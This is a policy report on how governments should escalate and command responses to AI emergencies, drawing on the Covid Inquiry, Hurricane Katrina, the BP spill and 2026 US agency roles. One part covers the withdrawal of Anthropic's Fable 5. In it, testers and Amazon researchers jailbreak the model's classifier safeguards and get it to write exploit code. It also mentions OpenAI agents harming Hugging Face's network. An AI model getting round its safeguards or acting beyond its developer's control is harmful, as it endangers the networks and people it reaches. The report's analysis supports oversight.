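Verifying the fault takes 8 hours. The report then passes through three layers of management at 4 hours each. Authorising a shutdown takes 10 hours, and carrying it out takes 6. That uses 36 of the 40 hours available, and a fourth layer of management would use the remaining 4.

Waiting has a price even when the deadline is far off. A 24-hour wait contains four doublings, so it multiplies the harm by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and 10 hospitals become 160. A single 4-hour layer multiplies it by 2^(4/6), or about 1.6. The price depends heavily on the doubling time:

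| Harm doubles every | Time available | Margin if the response needs 36 hours | Effect of one more 4-hour layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 80 hours | 44 hours to spare | 26% more harm |
| 6 hours | 40 hours | 4 hours to spare | 59% more harm |
| 3 hours | 20 hours | 16 hours late | 2.5 times the harm |
| 1 hour | 7 hours | 29 hours late | 16 times the harm |

In the last row, no reform of the approval chain would help, because the engineers would still be verifying the fault when time ran out. Only authority granted beforehand or an automatic stop could work at that speed. In the six-hour case, a simpler remedy is for managers to pass the report upward while engineers are still verifying it. The 8 hours of checking then overlap with the 12 hours of passing the report up, which cuts the total from 36 hours to 28 and more than halves the number of hospitals affected by the time the shutdown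 is complete.

Real incidents do not double so regularly. The agents inside Hugging Face were far busier on some days than on others, and any spread slows once it runs out of targets. But a responder can apply the method without a good forecast. Two counts taken an hour or two apart give a rough rate, and an escalation form should have a box for it. Epidemiologists already track doubling times, and security firms track "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move on from the first machine.

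### Britain in February and March 2020

The best-documented case of late escalation comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its second report, on political decisions, on 20 November 2025. In her statement on publication, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

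Scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread outside China and was causing many more serious cases in China than the official figures showed. All four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected and a very large number would die. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic.

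The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* gives several reasons why so little followed. Testing was so limited that ministers could not see how far the virus had spread. The Department of Health and Social Care gave them misleading assurances, and most people in government believed that the country was well prepared. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on the UK government to lead. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any of the emergency COBR meetings in this period, and that government work slowed over the half-term school holiday.

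Hallett also found that nobody had planned for a lockdown, which helps explain the delay. Officials could pass the 80% figure upward, but no rule required any action in response, and ministers who accepted the figure had no prepared measures to order. Chatham House, a London think tank, expects the same difficulty in an AI crisis and thinks a fully improvised response would probably take too long.

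By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. The UK government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions had come sooner.

Better information did not end the delays. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures that autumn, and its cases rose more slowly.

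The Inquiry's summary said modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That would mean the week's delay nearly doubled the number of deaths. Ed Humpherson, who heads the regulator of official statistics, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026) that this wording overstated the certainty of a model that depends on assumptions. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the Inquiry the figure, that the model had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown.

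Connah (2026) replied for the Inquiry the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence. Other critics went further. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford attacked the figure in a post that GB News covered in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. A columnist for UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths.

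The regulator's correction matters because the 23,000 figure does not measure what compulsion alone would have achieved. The corrected version is more useful for judging the effect of a late alarm, since it estimates what would have happened if the whole response had started a week sooner. It is still one model's estimate, but the finding that February was wasted is based separately on what ministers knew and when they acted. A larger weakness for planners is that inquiries study alarms that turned out to be right, and not the months when officials ignored a frightening report and nothing happened.

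### False alarms and how to survive them

If missing an emergency does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should declare an emergency whenever its probability is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The ratio is invented, but a low threshold is typical for rare disasters, and officials who follow it will raise many false alarms.

People stop responding to unexplained false alarms. Suppose that each one makes everyone an hour slower to respond next time. If harm doubles every six hours, six false alarms would double the damage done by the real emergency that follows. Gomez and colleagues recognise that escalating on weak evidence can cause disruption and reduce confidence in the process, while waiting lets avoidable harm spread, but they do not estimate the size of either danger.

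The researchers identify a kind of false alarm that the criteria themselves cause. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because people use ChatGPT worldwide, a rule that escalates harm spreading across borders would keep this incident escalated permanently, and officials would soon ignore it. The researchers suggest setting a normal level for such harms and escalating when the rate jumps, as banks do with fraud losses.

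Officials should be able to declare a provisional emergency on suspicion, so that being wrong does less harm. The declaration would alert responders, preserve logs and warn others who may be exposed. The reasoning behind Gomez and colleagues' worst-case scoring supports this. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a loss may be permanent and its size is uncertain, there is value in keeping options open until better information arrives. The same argument applies to the response, because switching off a system that hospitals depend on may itself do permanent harm. Suspicion alone should therefore justify only steps that responders can reverse, and a decision to stop a system should have to meet a separate threshold.

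A provisional declaration should also lapse at a fixed time unless someone renews it. Otherwise it can stay in force because nobody wants to call it off. The interval between renewals has to suit the speed of the incident, because one that doubles every six hours grows 16-fold between daily reviews.

When officials stand down, they should say publicly what they suspected, what evidence changed their minds and who made the decision, and they should not punish whoever raised the alarm. The Covid Inquiry was similarly open in correcting its own overstatement, publishing its letter of reply beside the report. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly proposes that officials tie any secrecy to a specific risk and review it later.

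### Who may raise the alarm

Many people should be able to raise the alarm, but only a few should be able to declare an emergency. The American cyber plan already works roughly like this. A company that has been attacked can report to the federal cyber centre, the FBI or the agency that oversees its industry, and may offer its own view of the severity, but it cannot set up a coordination group itself. The agency that receives the report consults the others about whether to form one. The National Security Council's senior committees or the White House's cyber response group can order one, and any two of the agencies that regularly sit on the response group can ask for one. A group can also form when a significant incident hits infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic.

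For AI, voluntary reports are a weak starting point because developers, who usually see the warning signs first, have the least incentive to report them, as Gomez and colleagues point out. Even a well-meaning company can set its reporting threshold too high. OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not tell the police because the case did not meet its threshold of credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. The eight-question test would also have missed this case because AI did not cause the shooting, so warnings of this kind need a separate route to the police.

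A developer should therefore have a duty to report when a written trigger is met, and a regulator should be able to open a case without waiting for the developer. Outsiders also need a way to report, because a reporting desk that accepts only companies' reports would have missed the following two cases. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. They reported it, and the exposure was closed within hours. When Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news, no developer's systems showed a signal, and intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaign.

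The power to declare should belong to a short list of named officials and their deputies, any one of whom can act alone at any hour. Requiring two agencies to agree, as one of the American routes does, guards against a rash or politically motivated declaration but adds another approval step. If that step takes four hours and the harm doubles every six, the delay increases the harm by 59%. The fixed-hour review can provide the same protection afterwards, as long as the reviewers did not make the declaration.

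## Deciding who is in charge

An official who declares an AI emergency must also put someone in charge of the response. Governments have five main options: appoint one commander, name a lead agency, form a unified command, put a coordinator in the White House or its equivalent, or leave the company in command and support it. American governments have tried all five in large emergencies, and official reviews describe in some detail how each went wrong.

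### One commander

A single commander needs the legal power to direct everyone at the incident, or at least control of the people and money they depend on. The main advantage is speed, because the commander can settle arguments about what to do first. The arrangement breaks down when a second person seems to hold the same post, as happened after Hurricane Katrina.

Hurricane Katrina reached the Louisiana coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,300 people. Three reviews followed in 2006: *A Failure of Initiative*, by a House select committee; *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina: Lessons Learned*, by the White House; and *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, by the Senate's homeland security committee.

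Under the Stafford Act, the president appoints a federal coordinating officer for each affected state. In Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, this was William Lokey of FEMA. But the National Response Plan, then eight months old, also let the homeland security secretary send a "principal federal official" as his representative. On 30 August the secretary, Michael Chertoff, chose FEMA's director, Michael Brown. Brown looked like Lokey's superior but had no legal authority over him. The House committee found that Brown had not completed the training for the role and that his appointment caused considerable confusion. Brown later told senators that he had gone straight to the White House because dealing with Chertoff's department would have wasted time. The overlap ended in September, when Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard took both jobs.

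The plan also had a label, "Incident of National Significance", for events that called for a full federal response. Chertoff applied it on the Tuesday evening, more than a day after landfall. The House committee thought he should have done so on the Saturday, when forecasters expected a very strong hurricane to hit New Orleans and the president had already declared an emergency in Louisiana. But the plan counted any presidential emergency declaration as an Incident of National Significance, so the label already formally applied, and officials could not tell what Chertoff's declaration was supposed to trigger. AI planners could avoid this confusion by having the declaration name the commander.

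The troops had two chains of command. About 50,000 members of the National Guard answered to state governors, while about 20,000 active-duty troops answered to the president through Lieutenant General Russel Honoré and the military's Northern Command. Late on 2 September the White House proposed that one general report to both the president and the governor of Louisiana, Kathleen Blanco, who declined. The White House review found that the split worsened communication and coordination problems. The split also had a legal advantage, because Guard troops under a governor may enforce the law and active-duty troops generally may not.

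Congress fixed much of this. In 2006 it gave FEMA's administrator a direct line to the president in disasters and barred principal federal officials from directing coordinating officers. A new national plan dropped the "Incident of National Significance" designation in 2008. A 2011 law made a "dual-status" commander the usual arrangement when the Guard and active-duty troops both deploy. This officer answers to the governor for the Guard and to the president for the active-duty troops.

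By September 2024, when Hurricane Helene devastated western North Carolina, a dual-status commander could lead both state and federal troops there. GAO's reviews since then have focused on a shortage of staff. On 1 November 2024, after Helene and Hurricane Milton, only 4% of FEMA's incident management workforce was available to deploy, according to the 2025 edition of GAO's high-risk list. In *Federal Response Workforce Readiness* (2025), GAO put the share at 12% at the start of the next hurricane season. Clear authority is of limited use to a commander without staff to deploy, and the government has far fewer AI specialists than disaster staff.

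### A lead agency

A lead agency coordinates the others without commanding them. It needs expertise in the hazard, enough staff to run a long response, and other agencies willing to follow it. Unlike a commander appointed on the day, it already has offices, budgets and contacts when the emergency begins. Problems arise when one agency has the expertise and another has the equipment.

In early 2020, American plans put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in the lead for a pandemic, with FEMA in support. The health secretary, Alex Azar, chaired the White House task force from late January until Vice President Mike Pence replaced him on 26 February. On 19 March, 48 days after HHS declared a public health emergency, FEMA took over the operational lead.

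Putting FEMA in charge made sense because it had regional offices across the country, long experience moving supplies, and access to disaster money after the president declared a national emergency on 13 March. But the plans had given it a supporting role, and its staff had to learn the market for masks and ventilators while every state was trying to buy them. With a major disaster declared in all 50 states for the first time, no state had much to lend.

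Six months later, in September 2020, GAO recommended that HHS and FEMA write down their responsibilities for medical supplies as the work moved back to HHS. The departments disagreed, pointing to what they had already done. In January 2022 GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its high-risk list and listed unclear roles among failings that went back more than a decade. These findings do not establish that FEMA was the wrong choice, but they are evidence against changing leaders in the middle of a crisis without first writing down who takes over each job.

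### Unified command and the cyber model

Unified command suits emergencies in which no participant has legal authority over the others. Its members must be able to commit their organisations immediately, and there must be few enough of them to reach agreement. The danger is that nobody can break a tie, so the group either waits or settles for a plan that no member objects to.

The federal government handles serious cyberattacks in roughly this way. Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which the White House (2016) issued under President Barack Obama, calls for "unity of effort" in significant cyber incidents. It splits the federal work into three lines of effort that run at the same time:

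- The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, which means investigating the attack, collecting evidence and disrupting the attacker.
- The Department of Homeland Security, through what is now CISA, leads asset response, which means helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means working out who the attacker is and what they may do next.

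If a gang locks a hospital's records, for example, FBI agents hunt for the gang while CISA's engineers warn other users of the same software and help the hospital recover. The hospital still runs its own network. In a significant incident, the three lead agencies meet in the Unified Coordination Group, which cannot override any agency's authority.

Agencies used the system in December 2020, when they formed a group after Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, and again in 2021 after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. GAO reviewed both groups in January 2022 and found that they gave agencies a central place to coordinate and that bringing in private companies helped, but that agencies often shared information slowly and with difficulty.

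PPD-41 appears to still be in force but under review. A March 2025 order on disaster preparedness started a review of federal response policies that did not include the directive, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO aims to streamline critical infrastructure resilience*. Later, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* described plans to re-examine the directive and update who leads incident response. Neither article reports that PPD-41 has been replaced.

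The PPD-41 model would have been a poor fit for the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The FBI would have looked for the attacker and CISA would have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI, the only party that could stop the agents, would have had no place in the response except as a suspect. An AI version of PPD-41 needs a fourth line of effort for controlling the AI system, and its lead should be able to work with the developer without also building a case against it.

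### A coordinator in the White House

A White House coordinator needs the president's visible backing. Cabinet secretaries do not take orders from one another, but they usually listen to someone who speaks for the president, and chief executives return that person's calls. This makes the White House the natural place to settle disputes between departments, such as whether to shut down a model that banks depend on and intelligence agencies want to study.

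The first large test for AI came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes the White House as the centre of the response in its guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Chief of staff Susie Wiles joined meetings with Anthropic, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order that followed. But that office has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon notes that power in the White House is informal and can shift quickly.

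Leadership shifted in November with news that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, is leaving the government. He lost favour in clashes with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026) in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. Four months earlier he had been the public face of a new group that links AI developers with essential services.

Making a White House office permanent does not guarantee that it will be staffed. Congress created one for pandemic preparedness after Covid, and by the summer of 2025 it had almost no staff. A White House coordinator is therefore better suited to settling disputes for a few days than to running an operation for months, and the people who run the operation should be able to carry on if the coordinator leaves.

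### The company in command

When only the company understands the system and can reach the controls, it is quickest to leave the company in command while officials support and monitor it. This requires that the company put the public's interest ahead of its own and that the government be able to tell whether it is doing so.

The closest precedent is the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a spill normally carries out and pays for the clean-up under federal direction. When BP's well blew out on 20 April, killing 11 workers, only the oil industry had the ships, robots and engineers to close a well nearly a mile under water. The president's commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the officials supervising BP at first lacked the expertise to judge its plans. Officials initially estimated the leak at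 1,000 barrels a day and then 5,000, but it was more than 50,000. Oversight improved once government scientists, under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, began to examine BP's proposals and question its engineers. BP stopped the flow on 15 July, after 87 days.

Throughout the 2010 oil spill, many people on the coast believed that BP was in charge of the government. An AI developer would face the same suspicion and could mislead more easily, because an AI emergency would be harder for outsiders to see than oil on a beach. The scientists who helped officials then had weeks to catch up, but in an AI emergency the government would need people who already knew the model.

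A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security complicates putting a company in command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that national security personnel depend on. This is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a tool that troops are using. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault overnight may need that approval before it can withdraw the model from those users, and the public text does not specify which official would give it.

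### Who leads on AI in Washington

In June 2026, President Trump divided up the federal work on AI security in two documents, NSPM-11 and the 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order created the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability passes a threshold that agencies set through classified tests. The table lists each body's assigned work and what it could offer in an emergency.

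| Body | Main role in 2026 | Strength in an emergency | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair | Close ties to banks | Little experience with AI before April 2026 |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps willing companies secure theirs | Deep technical staff | Emergency orders reach only national security systems |
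| CISA | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies; helps hospitals and utilities get security tools | Contacts in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors | Has lost about a third of its staff |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers | Knows the models and the companies | No power to compel; the order only requires other agencies to consult NIST |

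The NSA has the closest thing to standing command authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets the NSA director issue an emergency directive telling the head of any agency that runs a national security system (a classified, military or intelligence network) to take "any lawful action" to protect it. The directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but not a developer's own products.

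Neither June document names anyone to lead the response to an AI emergency. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its public text does not assign the work to anyone. A classified annex, due in early September, may do so. The definition is also too narrow, because it covers recovery from performance problems and data loss in AI systems. It leaves out cases like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents performed well and harmed someone else's network.

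The formal roles were a poor guide to which agency would act. Neither document gave a task to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, yet within weeks the department used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. Horizon's guide warned that the leading agencies could be different again in six months.

In July the administration set up the coordination group that Cairncross announced. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on July 15 that the group brings together AI developers and essential services to share information about software flaws and coordinate responses. The group is meant to handle flaws that AI finds. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion the next day, and the accounts it and OpenAI later published do not mention the group.

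#### The task force without CISA

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, as its joint head and lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the members. The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers to assess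 three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

CISA is not on the White House AI task force. Geller (2026) noted this the day after the announcement, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Four weeks later, experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The task force is an advisory body with a deadline, so CISA's absence does not change who would handle an emergency today. It matters because the task force may settle who would handle one next year. On 12 November, its members discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered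 cyberattack reporting*. Much of CISA's work is with such firms.

The administration could reply that CISA is not fit to lead. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, never replaced its chief AI officer, and did not get early access to Mythos when other agencies did, as Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. Some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts. But CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told staff of plans to hire more than 300 people and insisted to Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was ready for its part in the June order.

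#### Proposals for a clearer lead

Several outsiders want a named lead, but they disagree on which agency it should be. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), published in August, covers a report that proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would give developers access to a range of federal services, but the proposal treats AI companies mainly as targets to protect. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) ask for clear accountability at the top and safeguards against autonomous AI in critical infrastructure.

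*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) makes the most detailed proposal. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it seven months before the June order. CAISI would become the lead agency for AI risks, with enough funding for the role. The National Security Council and the White House science office would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress and give agencies a place to coordinate. Officials would write contingency plans for particular scenarios so that they could act faster. For emergencies, CNAS wants AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks, and it wants a standing process for reviewing incidents afterwards.

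In June, the administration instead made NSA responsible for judgements about dangerous models. Horizon's guide reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the testing. CNAS has the better case on expertise, since CAISI already works with the developers. But CNAS does not specify in its recommendations who would command once an incident starts, and an agency that leads on risks may not be able to run a response. CAISI's staff test models, and they have no field offices or experience of getting help to hospitals.

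### Whether incident command works among strangers

Choosing a commander assumes that other people will follow one. Sociologists and management scholars have argued for decades about when they do.

The sociologist Russell Dynes attacked the whole approach in *Community Emergency Planning* (1994). He argued that planners had borrowed the military assumption that disaster produces chaos and only command can restore order. But field research had found that people and organisations mostly keep functioning, help one another and improvise. Dynes therefore wanted planners to build on what communities already do, through coordination and joint problem-solving, rather than try to replace it with a chain of command.

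Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre drew on the work of urban search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters for *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006). They found that ICS worked best when its users already belonged to one community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged during the response. Fire services meet these conditions most days, but a response that mixes volunteers, companies and agencies that have never met does not. Buck and his colleagues saw no reason to think that adopting ICS would create the missing relationships.

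Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found more flexibility when they studied a large California fire department in *The Incident Command System* (2001). As crews worked, commanders added or dropped positions, people switched roles, and decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, while the formal hierarchy stayed in place. When a plan failed, the crews could pull back and start again. In *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009), Donald Moynihan compared several emergencies, including the 2001 attack on the Pentagon and Hurricane Katrina. He described ICS as a hierarchy laid over a network of independent organisations, and found that trust from earlier work together strongly affected whether the hierarchy held together.

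The scholars mostly agree on the evidence, because the fire crews that Bigley and Roberts observed are the kind of community in which the critics expect ICS to succeed. They still disagree about how to work with strangers. Dynes would not try to command them, while Moynihan's findings suggest getting acquainted before an emergency. All this work rests on case studies, so planners cannot use it to determine how much trust is enough.

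An AI emergency would bring together a developer's on-call engineer, a CISA duty officer, a hospital's head of IT and perhaps an intelligence analyst. Most of them will never have met, and only some will have used ICS. Staff cuts at CISA have made this worse. An industry source told Axios that companies have since found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Dynes's argument also applies here, because outside researchers found the exposed database at Moltbook, and a command structure that ignored such people would lose their help. It makes sense to build each response around existing working relationships, even if a simpler chain of command would put someone else in charge.

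### Which arrangement fits which emergency

That rule leads to different commanders for different events. The table gives a first choice for each event and the point at which command should transfer.

| Emergency | Who should lead at the start | When command should move |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misbehaves on its developer's own systems | The company, with a federal liaison on the line | When harm reaches outsiders, or the company cannot show that it can stop the agent |
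| Someone attacks an AI company or steals a model's weights | The FBI, CISA and intelligence leads under PPD-41 | When someone uses the stolen model to cause harm |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | HHS for the outbreak, with FEMA for supplies and the FBI for the criminal case | When the main danger becomes further misuse of the model |
| A fault spreads through a widely used model | Unified command of the developer, CISA and the affected sectors' regulators | When members cannot agree on a shutdown by a fixed hour |
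| An AI system acts beyond its developer's control | One federal commander, named in advance | When responders regain control and only recovery remains |

In the first case, an official who took over in the first hour would mostly slow the company down. But the company should not judge its own containment. BP's early record is a reason to put people from CAISI beside the developer's engineers at once, with access to the same logs.

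Health agencies should stay in charge of the response to a biological attack even if a chatbot helped plan it, because the patients need the same care either way. The developer's role is to find out what information the model gave the attacker and whether anyone else has asked for it.

Choosing a lead agency is hardest when the emergency is a fault in a widely used model. Treasury would speak for banks and HHS for hospitals, and they could have good reasons to disagree about shutting the model down. In this case, a White House coordinator should be included solely to settle questions the unified command cannot. Because the harm grows while a tie lasts, the members should agree at the start when an unresolved question goes to the coordinator.

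Only the last case calls for a single commander from the start, and it is the one the public documents cover least. CISA is the strongest candidate to provide the commander, despite its losses, because it already works with the civilian agencies and all the infrastructure sectors that would have to act. NSA has more technical expertise, but its secrecy would make it a difficult partner for hospitals, power companies and foreign governments. CAISI would provide the specialists who understand the model. The case for CISA weakens as experienced employees leave, and if the cuts continue, the role may have to go to whichever agency still has a duty officer the developers know. The commander would still lack the legal power to order a private developer to shut down a model.

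## Legal power to stop an AI system

In an emergency, a company may have to switch off a model, halt a training run, cut off a customer's computing power or preserve its logs. Without a law that requires the company to comply, the commander can only ask. Where such a law exists, it usually gives the power to one particular official, who may not be the commander. When the US government wanted an AI model withdrawn in June 2026, the commerce secretary gave the order because he controls exports.

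### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public form, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. These safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the hacking ability that had worried US officials since April.

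A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards. On launch day, a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made one that worked for single questions after only a few hours of access. After two more days of work, it sometimes succeeded in multi-step tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that someone from the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both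 models down, and did not describe the threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before letting any foreign national anywhere use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to the Bloomberg account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

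Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The administration made its case afterwards, mainly through David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in the barrier between Fable and Mythos, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had declined officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that a senior White House official told Politico that officials had first begged the company for hours to work with them. Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House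 to shut down*, notes that nobody explained the basis for this suspicion and that Anthropic denied officials had ever raised it.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its conduct. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

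Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. This comparison is the best public evidence on the technical question, and other researchers can check it. But officials had to decide on 12 June, before anyone had run the comparison, and a developer has a strong incentive to call a jailbreak narrow. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

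#### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to an approved list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and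 Google, it began drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into real attacks, and how easily others can find them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable began to return on 1 July.

### What the order got wrong

The letter worked as a way to stop a model quickly. The order came less than a day after Amazon's first call, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. Kessler explained to the committee that such letters, unlike ordinary licences, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

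But export controls were poorly suited to the danger, because they keep technology from foreigners and the worry about Fable was that anybody might use it to attack computers. The order barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using the model but not an American criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company that checked passports at sign-up could have complied by blocking foreigners and left the jailbroken model available to everyone else in the United States.

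The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach a foreign military's intelligence service. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two novel steps in his reasoning. He treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give it the power to regulate such use. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. If a commander relies on a novel reading of a statute, a court may overturn the order in the middle of the emergency.

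The department never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department seldom publishes such letters, which it has often used to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Secrecy does less harm when only one exporter and one buyer are involved, but here Anthropic's competitors had to work out from press reports whether their own models might be next. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

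That last question concerned the order's other weakness, which was that it stated no conditions for lifting it. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but not what Anthropic had to repair or how anyone would test the repair. The closest thing to such a condition was Sacks's post on X the next day. If the letter had named the flaw and the test, Anthropic and the government could have spent the first weekend working on the classifier instead of arguing about what the concern was.

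### What other laws allow

The table sets out the export control statute beside five other laws that officials might use.

| Law | When it applies | What officials can do | Main limits | A model running only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
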